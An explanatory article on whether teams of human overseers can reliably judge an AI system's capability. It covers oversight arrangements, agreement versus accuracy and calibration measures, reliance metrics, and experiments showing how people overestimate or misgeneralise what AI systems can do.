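# Can teams of human overseers judge an AI system's capability reliably?

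## What a team overseeing an AI system is asked to judge

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people, called overseers, watch an AI system at work, with the power to correct or stop it. Overseers can seldom check everything a system produces with equal care, so they need to judge what it can and cannot do. Organisations often ask several people to make this judgement, hoping that a group will judge better than one person would. Whether it does depends partly on what exactly the group is judging.

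The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that oversight means at least one human operator monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight is deliberate, meaning that somebody has to appoint and train the overseers, and that several people often share it. In one of their examples, hospital staff use different evidence to oversee an AI tool that searches head scans for bleeding. The radiologists on duty use the tool and correct its mistakes for individual patients, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance.

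Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this kind of understanding. In the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its "capacities and limitations", disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. For certain biometric identifications, at least two people must separately confirm the match. These duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The consultancy EY counts medical devices among those products.

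### Where a person can step in

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "human-in-the-loop" broadly, as any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a sharper distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is *in* the loop and works as a gate, as when a machine acts only after a human approves. If the system carries on regardless, and the person could only have prevented or changed the result, the person is *on* the loop and works as a switch, as when a human has limited time to object. A compulsory signature counts as a gate even when the signer barely looks, so a person can be in the loop and still notice nothing.

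Corrections also differ in timing. A person may watch live and step in at once, read the logs every week and change how the system behaves from then on, or set limits before it runs. Emergency braking in a self-driving car, one of Baum and Laux's cases, happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the triggering distance beforehand. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the term *over* the loop for people who set objectives and review a system's aggregate performance, which is the closest of these positions to judging capability itself.

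AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, so their designers have to choose when to consult a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the common patterns. The agent may pause for approval before a consequential action, act and then show the result before committing it, or run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. This choice affects what the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later step. Two members of a team could therefore form different opinions of the same agent if one read its sensible plans and the other inspected its botched results.

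### Capability, trust, reliance and the correctness of one output

Capability here means how often a system succeeds on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. A capability judgement is a person's or team's estimate of that success rate, either overall or for one kind of task.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a more philosophical definition, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". Capability in this sense underlies performance, which is what the system shows on a given occasion. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they have to infer it from results on many tasks, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats this inference as the central difficulty of measuring capability well. A single success or failure doesn't settle whether a system has a capability. *Agentic Large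 Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to a child failing a test because she misunderstands how the question is worded; the format of a prompt or a limit on the output can make a language model fail in much the same way. Since a system that learns from data will make occasional mistakes, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) proposes measuring a failure rate instead of declaring the system faulty after a single error. A failure rate is cruder than the philosophical notion, but one can check an estimate against it.

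The rate can vary a good deal between kinds of task, which an overall figure doesn't show. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports estimates for several AI systems on eight groups of abilities. Language and the recall of general knowledge ranked among the strongest and action planning among the weakest, and the order was largely the same across systems.

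Trust, by contrast, is an attitude held by a person. Empirical studies most often define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition quoted in *In AI We Trust?* (2019). *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) separates this attitude from trustworthiness, a property of the system that would justify trust. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

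Reliance is a behavior, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that it can occur with hardly any trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will mostly get the right answer, but Raees and Papangelis consider this mere compliance because the person has not told good advice from bad.

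Lastly there is the correctness of one output: whether this letter, diagnosis or piece of code is right.

Judging a single output is different from judging a system's capability, which can also vary with the kind of task. Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to draft medical referrals. The tool reads a family doctor's notes, picks the hospital department, sets the urgency and writes the letter. A doctor, a nurse and an administrator review each draft and accept it, correct it or send it back. In this made-up example, an audit checks 200 of the tool's unedited drafts against the patients' records and finds 180 of them right, so the tool's capability on this mix of letters is 90 per cent. It got 152 of the 160 routine referrals right (95 per cent), but only 28 of the 40 urgent ones (70 per cent).

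Before the audit, the three reviewers estimated the tool's accuracy at "about nine in ten". They were right overall, but they assumed that the figure also held for urgent referrals, where it was twenty points too high. A draft now marks a patient with a suspicious lump as routine, and all three accept it. They have misjudged this output and, by accepting it, over-relied on the tool, even though their overall estimate was accurate. A more pessimistic team might have estimated 60 per cent, which is far too low, and still caught the mistake because its members read every draft with suspicion.

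Trust in a tool can also differ from reliance on it. The nurse may give the tool a low score on a trust questionnaire and still approve nearly all its drafts, because forty letters are waiting and the clinic closes at six. A researcher would infer from the questionnaire alone that she checks drafts strictly, or from her acceptance rate alone that she thinks highly of the tool. In either case, the researcher wouldn't know how often she thinks the tool is right, because nobody asked her.

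### Separately, by discussion or in sequence

A joint judgement is any single judgement that comes from several people. The simplest kind is a pooled judgement, which is computed from judgements they make separately. If the doctor puts the tool's success rate at 96 per cent, the nurse at 88 and the administrator at 71, their average is 85 and their median, the middle value, is 88. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to send a letter, the equivalent is a vote, and the result depends on the voting rule as well as the votes. Under majority rule, two reviewers can send a letter over the third one's objection. If any one reviewer can block a letter, fewer bad letters get out, but the clinic also holds back more good ones.

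People reach a consensus judgement by discussing until they agree. Medicine regularly uses multidisciplinary team meetings for this, in which specialists settle a patient's treatment plan together. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) use these meetings to argue that teams often carry out clinical oversight, whereas much thinking about AI oversight imagines a decision maker "in the loop". They also point out that the members of a clinical team do not have equal standing. Seniority shapes the outcome, and each admitted patient has a named consultant who carries responsibility.

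In a sequential judgement, one person checks another's judgement. Morgan and colleagues describe senior doctors who question juniors closely about what they recommend and why. The errors this can catch depend on what the first person passes on. If the nurse at the clinic reads all the draft letters and forwards only the doubtful ones, the doctor never sees a bad letter that the nurse thought was good. If the doctor reads every letter with the nurse's verdict attached, she could catch it, but she knows the nurse's verdict before she forms her own.

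Real teams mix these arrangements, and a team can use any of them to judge single outputs without ever stating a judgement of the system's capability. The three reviewers might vote on every letter for a year without agreeing on how often the tool is right. Even if they did agree on a figure, it could be wrong.

"Separately" also needs care, because reviewers can work apart from one another and still depend on the same tool. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a machine from people who form it through the machine and could not have reached the same view without it. Three reviewers who never speak to each other are in the second group if they all read the tool's summary of the notes instead of the notes.

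### Better than whom?

The claim that teams judge better than individuals needs a standard of comparison, and at least three are in use. If the true rate is 90 per cent, the pooled estimate of 85 in the earlier example is off by 5 points. The doctor is off by 6, the nurse by 2 and the administrator by 19, an average of 9. The pooled estimate is therefore more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best one, the nurse.

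The fair comparison depends on what the clinic would do without a team. If it would pick one reviewer more or less at random, the team should be compared with its average member. If it knows that the nurse is the best judge, it should compare the team with her, and on these figures it would do better to ask her alone. But it has to know this before the audit, because afterwards someone will always turn out to have been closest, and on a single estimate that may be luck.

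The remaining standard is the AI system with no human check at all. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a related distinction: testing an AI system by itself answers one question, and testing people and the system together answers another, namely how much more they achieve in combination. The EDPS warns against assuming that the combination must be the better one. Left alone, the referral tool gets 180 letters in 200 right. Suppose the reviewers repair 12 of the 20 bad letters but, through needless corrections, spoil 15 good ones. The clinic now sends out 177 correct letters. The team has caught most of the tool's errors and still done worse than no review. (A count like this treats all errors as equal. If the repaired letters were urgent and the spoiled ones trivial, the review may well have been worth having.)

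This last standard suits decisions about outputs. The nearest equivalent for a capability judgement would be the system's own forecast of how often it will be right, if it gives one.

### What hangs on the estimate

Capability judgements matter because organisations use them to decide how much to delegate to an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends letting the people in charge relax the requirement to approve an AI agent's actions as the agent demonstrates reliability. Similarly, one interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), speaking of the energy industry, wants people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. This policy seems sensible, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the system's capability, and people's confidence can grow even when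 the system's performance doesn't justify it.

Overestimating a system's capability leads people to hand over tasks they should keep. If the clinic believes the tool gets 90 per cent of urgent referrals right and stops reviewing them, it expects 4 bad letters in 40 and gets 12. Something comparable seems to have happened with a symptom checker from Babylon Health, which was part of a family-doctor service in Britain's National Health Service. According to the EDPS, a 2018 report from the health-care regulator described cases in which the checker had missed serious conditions, including heart attacks. Testing before release reduces this danger but cannot remove it, at least for agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, which leaves part of the judging to whoever oversees it in use.

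An estimate that is too low leads people to withhold tasks needlessly. If three reviewers each take five minutes to check a routine referral letter, they spend a total of 40 hours on 160 letters. If the tool is right on 95 per cent of these letters, one reviewer might be enough, depending on how much harm the 8 bad letters could do, but a team that believes the rate is 60 per cent will not consider using only one. A bad urgent letter may be discovered when a patient suffers, but no similar event exposes unnecessary checking, so the clinic may never find out that its estimate was wrong.

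## Agreement, accuracy and calibration are different properties

An organisation that cannot easily check its estimate of an AI system's capability may be reassured when several overseers reach the same estimate. The word "reliable" encourages this, because researchers who study ratings call a judgement reliable if another person would give much the same one, whereas in everyday speech a reliable judgement is one that tends to be right. If three judges put a system's success rate at 80, 81 and 82 per cent, and it actually succeeds on 60 per cent of its tasks, they agree almost perfectly but are all at least 20 points too high.

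### Measuring agreement

Two people can give the same answer very often for a dull reason. Say two overseers each check 100 outputs and each mark 90 of them as right. They give the same verdict on 84. But if each had handed out 90 "rights" at random, they would still have matched on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Leading Towards a Translation Readiness Framework*, a review of AI for diagnosing eye disease, used it to check its own reviewers' choice of studies:

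κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The two overseers have a kappa of 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, even though they agree 84 per cent of the time.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* starts from a model in which each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an amount for the thing rated, an amount for the rater (who may be generous or strict across the board) and a leftover error. If σ²ₛ, σ²ᵣ and σ²ₑ are the variances of the amounts for things, raters and error, the coefficient for a single rater has two main forms:

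consistency = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

absolute agreement = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

A rater who gives generous scores across the board lowers absolute agreement but not consistency. Both measures compare differences between the things rated with differences between ratings of the same thing, so neither can be calculated from three estimates of a single rate. Suppose, then, that the three judges, A, B and C, and a fourth judge, D, each estimate the system's success rate on four kinds of task.

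| Kind of task | True rate (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising notes | 60 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 61 |
| Coding diagnoses | 50 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 51 |
| Drafting letters | 70 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 71 |
| Booking follow-ups | 40 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 41 |

B is always 1 point above A, and C is always 2 points above A. These constant gaps leave no residual error, so the judges' consistency is exactly 1. The variance is about 167 between tasks and 1 between judges, which makes their absolute agreement 0.99. If D, who is always 19 points below A, replaces C, the gaps are still constant and consistency stays at 1, but the variance between judges rises to 127 and absolute agreement drops to 0.57. By the bands that *Scoring reading parameters* takes from Koo and Li, the panel falls from "excellent" (above 0.9) to "moderate" (0.5 to 0.75), even though it has become more accurate, because D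 is within a point of the truth on every task.

Which form of agreement matters depends on what the ratings are for. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for picking out the highest and lowest rated, but a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement. A clinic that wants to hand over whichever task the system does best would choose letters, whoever's figures it used. If it hands over every task rated above 75 per cent, it would hand over two tasks using A's figures and none using D's.

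*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating the consistency and absolute-agreement forms together with an older one-way version, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic differences between raters. The formula is worth checking too, because the label can be wrong. The formula that *Leading Towards a Translation Readiness Framework* labels "absolute agreement" has no term for the raters, which makes it the consistency form.

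The coefficients also depend on how varied the tasks are. If the four success rates had been so similar that the variance between tasks was only 1, A, B and C would score 0.5 for absolute agreement, even though they never differed by more than 2 points. Raters may also agree more because they share a tool. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* used intraclass correlations to compare physicians' agreement with and without AI assistance. A rise in agreement with assistance would be hard to interpret by itself, because physicians who all copy one system will agree whether or not it is right.

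### Accuracy, bias and the margin on the truth

None of the coefficients uses the table's column of true rates, but measuring accuracy requires it. The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the measured rate. A judge's bias is the average of their errors with the signs kept, and their mean absolute error is the average with the signs removed. Judge A has a bias of +20 points. A judge who is 20 points too high on two tasks and 20 too low on the other two has no bias but a mean absolute error of 20 points. Liljequist and colleagues use "bias" for systematic differences between raters, so a panel whose members are all 20 points too high could be free of bias in their sense.

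The measured rate is itself an estimate. If the 60 per cent comes from 50 tasks, drawn independently from the work the system will do, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 points, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 46 to 74. Estimates of 80 to 82 are still clearly too high. But 50 tasks can't settle whether a judge who said 66 was better than one who said 57. Getting the standard error down to 2 points would take 600 tasks. The audit of the clinic's referral tool had the same weakness where it mattered most, since 28 right out of 40 urgent letters also carries a standard error of about 7 points. (The evaluators may also have misunderstood what they were measuring, which no sample size will fix.)

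### Do accurate judges have to agree?

Judges' individual estimates can't all be accurate unless they roughly agree. If every judge is within 2 points of the truth, no two of them can be more than 4 points apart, so a wider spread means at least one judge is off by more than 2 points.

A joint judgement can be accurate even when the judges disagree. If the true score is 60, judges who say 40, 60 and 80 disagree badly, but their average is correct because errors in opposite directions cancel. Replacing C with D had a similar but smaller effect. The panel's average estimate for summarising notes fell from 81 to 74, so its error shrank from 21 points to 14 while its agreement got much worse.

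The objection still raises a practical worry. The average of 40, 60 and 80 is accurate partly because of who happened to be on the panel, and without the third judge it would be 50. A team also can't tell from its own answers whether the true value falls inside or outside their range. Widely spread answers are a reason to run more tests, but a team shouldn't skip those tests just because its answers are close together.

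### Calibration and telling cases apart

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If an overseer says "80 per cent" about a large number of outputs and 80 per cent of them turn out right, she is calibrated at that level. Capability estimates can be calibrated too. When judges give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure of, about nine in ten of the ranges should contain the true rate. Checking either kind of calibration takes many statements, and Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that people are typically not well calibrated.

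The Brier score grades such statements case by case:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that output i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. A lower Brier score is better, and an overseer who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the system is right 60 per cent of the time, an overseer who always says 80 per cent does worse than that, at 0.28, while one who always says 60 per cent scores 0.24. Another overseer might sort the outputs into two equal piles and say 90 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other. If those figures match the share of right outputs in each pile, her average estimate is still 60 per cent, but her Brier score is 0.15.

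The overseer who always says 60 and the one who sorts are both calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference by defining calibration relative to how cases are grouped. The probability a person gives for a case must equal the average for its group. If all cases are in one group, this is marginal calibration, the weakest kind, which a person can achieve without knowing anything about a particular case. If every case is its own group, a calibrated person knows the true probability for each. The clinic's reviewers, who rated their tool at nine in ten, were marginally calibrated but were not calibrated when the letters were grouped by urgency.

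The sorting overseer tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity, and measures it by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the sorting overseer scores 0.81, while an overseer who says 60 every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

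Li and Steyvers add that poor calibration can often be corrected afterwards, but poor discrimination is much harder to repair. If an overseer's estimates are always 20 points too high, her manager can subtract 20. But if she gives every output "60 per cent", no adjustment to her estimates will show which outputs are bad.

They also tested how discrimination affects joint decisions, using 145 people's classifications of deliberately distorted images and the answers of 20 versions of image-recognition software. They paired each person with each version and used a statistical rule to choose whichever answer looked more likely to be right, given its confidence. A less accurate partner with better discrimination could produce better joint answers than a more accurate one, whether that partner was the software or the person. The partners never conferred, so the result shows that better discrimination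 can improve joint answers, but not whether a real team would achieve that improvement.

### Reading a judgement off behaviour

In many experiments on human oversight, researchers record what people do with the AI's advice and draw conclusions from that, without ever asking them to estimate the AI's success rate. Suppose a nurse classifies 100 referrals as urgent or routine, sees the AI's answer to each and can then change her own. The AI is right on 80 and the nurse's first answers are right on 70. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. They differ on the remaining 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the nurse on 10. She switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is right and in 4 of the 10 where she is right. She keeps her answer whenever the two match.

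| Measure | Fraction | Nurse's score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice she follows ÷ all wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice she rejects ÷ all right advice | 8/80 = 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where she starts wrong and the AI is right | 12/20 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers she keeps ÷ cases where she starts right and the AI is wrong | 6/10 = 60% |

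The 14 cases behind the nurse's over-reliance score of 70 per cent include 10 in which she had already made the same mistake before she saw the AI's advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, the data look the same whether she relied on the AI in keeping her answer or ignored it. The measures of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance therefore exclude these cases.

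This requires the experimenter to collect a first answer and then, in this example, discard 70 cases in 100. Most researchers in this area already collect a first answer, and Raees and Papangelis found a procedure of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Eight of the studies also reported the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's (86 in 100 for the nurse). Eight reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as switches to the AI's answer divided by initial disagreements (16 in 30). Both fractions are calculated without checking whether the AI's advice was good.

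The two relative measures need to be read together, since a person can raise one and lower the other by deferring more. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

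The nurse's scores are contradictory. She got 78 answers right, and the AI alone would have got 80, which suggests she should have deferred to it more. But her over-reliance score suggests she should have deferred less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds this kind of contradiction in the research generally.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from which cases she follows it on. Someone who could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right would switch 20 times and finish with 90 correct answers. If that person could switch only 16 times, as the nurse did, the total would be 86. So the nurse loses 4 correct answers by switching too rarely (*reliance loss*) and 8 by switching on the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*).

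Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online workers answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the workers relied on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, the workers did follow it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The benchmark is high because it assumes an ideal chooser could have known each question's outcome, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version. People can therefore defer to a system about as often as its accuracy warrants and still be poor at spotting its mistakes.

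Inferring a capability judgement from behaviour is even harder. If the nurse could not tell the cases apart, her best policy would be to defer in every disagreement as long as she thought the AI was better than her. She would do so whether she put its success rate at 75 per cent or 99 per cent. Her choices would show how she ranked the AI against herself, but an experimenter who didn't know how she rated her own ability couldn't use them to work out her estimate of the AI's success rate.

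Von Felten and colleagues' experiment shows that people's reliance on AI advice can differ greatly even when the success rate they see is the same. The 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with advice from two AI tools, each of which gave 30 right and 30 wrong answers. One tool was trained on balanced data. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue far too often. Average relative AI reliance was 0.55 with the balanced tool and 0.12 with the other. Participants may have thought the second tool less accurate, or they may have noticed that it overdiagnosed dengue and stopped following its advice. The reliance scores are compatible with both explanations.

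Questionnaires are an imperfect measure of how much people rely on an AI system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance did follow the system's recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed them.

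## How individuals misjudge what an AI system can do

Averaging a team's judgments cancels errors only when some members overestimate an AI system and others underestimate it, so it matters whether most people err in the same direction. Most experiments report averages over many people, which can show an overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate but not how many individuals share it.

### Expecting too much, and too evenly

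Few experiments ask people to estimate an AI system's score and then compare the estimate with the real one. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, did this with 203 American crowd workers in January 2023. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and maths. After every set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an "AI system" or another person. Two-thirds then saw both real scores, and the rest got no feedback. Kelly and colleagues chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so any difference between the estimates for AI and human partners should come mainly from what people believed about AI.

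Participants who got no feedback rated the AI system an average of 3.0 points out of 12 higher than themselves, but rated another person only 0.8 points higher. Those who got feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points higher.

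Averaging several participants' estimates would preserve this lean. It is unclear how many people had it, since a mean of 3.0 could come from a moderate preference for AI in nearly everyone or a strong one in half of them. The models were much weaker than today's. A current language model would probably get most trivia questions right, so the same high expectations might now be accurate or even too low.

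To find out what lay behind the estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a score by two hidden quantities, the ability of the person and the difficulty of the test:

xᵢⱼ = f(aᵢ − dⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's score on question set j, aᵢ is the person's ability, dⱼ is the set's difficulty, and f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12 with some random noise. With enough people and sets, a researcher can estimate the abilities and difficulties from the scores. Kelly and colleagues also applied the formula to participants' guesses about their partner's scores, where a is the ability a participant believes the partner has and d is how hard the participant thinks the set was for the partner.

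A model that gives the partner a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later guesses better than one that gives it a single ability, so people do form separate impressions of what a system is good at. But participants expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together far more than a person's, even though the real pattern across topics was similar for both.

Participants at first underestimated the less accurate AI systems on maths and video games and overestimated them on the other two topics. As they saw the disappointing scores, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including the two they had already underestimated. After 16 sets, their estimates still clustered around the system's overall average, so they were too low where it was strong and too high where it was weak. The clinic's reviewers made a similar mistake when they assumed that their tool's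 90 per cent applied to urgent referrals too. A team whose members all judge this way could get the overall rate right, yet on each kind of task their estimates could all be too high or all be too low.

Participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done badly too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI system. This may make people's errors about AI more alike, because their estimates may all start from the same general idea of what AI can do. When they rate a human colleague, judges who know different things will start from different assumptions.

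### Generalising from one answer to another

Overseers see a system perform some tasks and have to guess how well it will perform others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses by asking people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. The tasks range from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

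For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the system's answer to the first didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the second. An answer about a television sitcom, for instance, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When people did change their estimates, the changes were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had done so and one that hadn't, it picked the right one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a rule that used only whether the first answer was correct.

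This suggests that people generalise in similar ways, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each test case recorded only the majority response of at least eight people, so it doesn't show how much individuals differed from the majority. Vafa and colleagues also drew the test cases from pairs that an earlier version of the predictor had rated as very likely or very unlikely to change beliefs, and those are probably easier to tell apart. They acknowledge that different people may generalise differently.

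People's shared way of generalising from what they see an AI system do can make a more capable system less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier than multivariable. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with all three kinds of problem. If they give it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong. Someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

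Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored how well the beliefs matched each model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The surer a person needs to be before using a model, the more the score penalises its mistakes. For someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For someone who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379, though the best model reached only 0.392. All eight models are now old. Some of the failures were odd by human standards. Meta's Llama-2 correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong.

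A system's mistakes seem to affect people's beliefs about it more than its successes do. BERT's average predicted chance that people would revise their estimate was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate if it failed on an easy task than if it failed on a hard one. If all the members of a team have seen a system make the same mistake on an easy task, they may all underestimate it.

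People can underestimate AI as well as overestimate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses "over-perception", where people think that making an AI system larger improves its work more than it does, but it also cites evidence of the opposite error. In experiments from 2015, people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In studies from 2019, consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks that seemed subjective, including some where algorithms often do better than people. So no single correction would fit everyone's opinion of AI, but colleagues who judge one system on one kind of task may still all err in the same direction.

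### Checking an answer can raise confidence in a wrong one

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test whether people correct an inflated opinion of an AI system once they check its answers. The experiments concerned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. The larger set of responses came from 106 freelancers in Britain, whose results form the main study in the later conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026).

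Each freelancer worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The experiment therefore measured how much they believed individual answers, not how often they thought GPT-4 was right overall.

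Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the 12 wrong ones, after doing their research. This happened even in a group of 39 who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their comments suggest this was because they often took finding nothing that contradicted GPT-4 as a sign that it was right. One participant who had struggled to understand a legal question went along with the AI because they thought it was usually right.

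Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Finding no contradiction can justify more confidence if the search would probably have found one had it existed. But people who correctly judged how much their searches could reveal would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. These participants became more confident, so they either gave too much weight to what they found or had given too little weight to GPT-4's answer when they first read it.

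The research roughly doubled the odds that participants assigned to the correct answer, mainly because GPT-4 was usually right. Participants also moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those were wrong. But they finished with about 74 per cent of the questions right, and accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given them 75 per cent. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its work, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy.

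Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 per cent correct, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50 and 58 per cent, lower than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to be sure, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the same AI answers made people judge more alike.

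In the earlier experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. They became more confident in the answer it had given before the discussion, whether or not that answer was right. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so someone who started at 50 per cent would end at about 82 or 69 per cent, respectively. Participants got 71 per cent of the questions right, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-3.5 alone.

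Half of the participants had first read arguments, written by GPT-3.5, for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the others on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that difference in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it replicates, reading arguments for both answers would reduce the errors that a team is most likely to share.

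These findings are less hopeful than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that participants' questioning of the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none.

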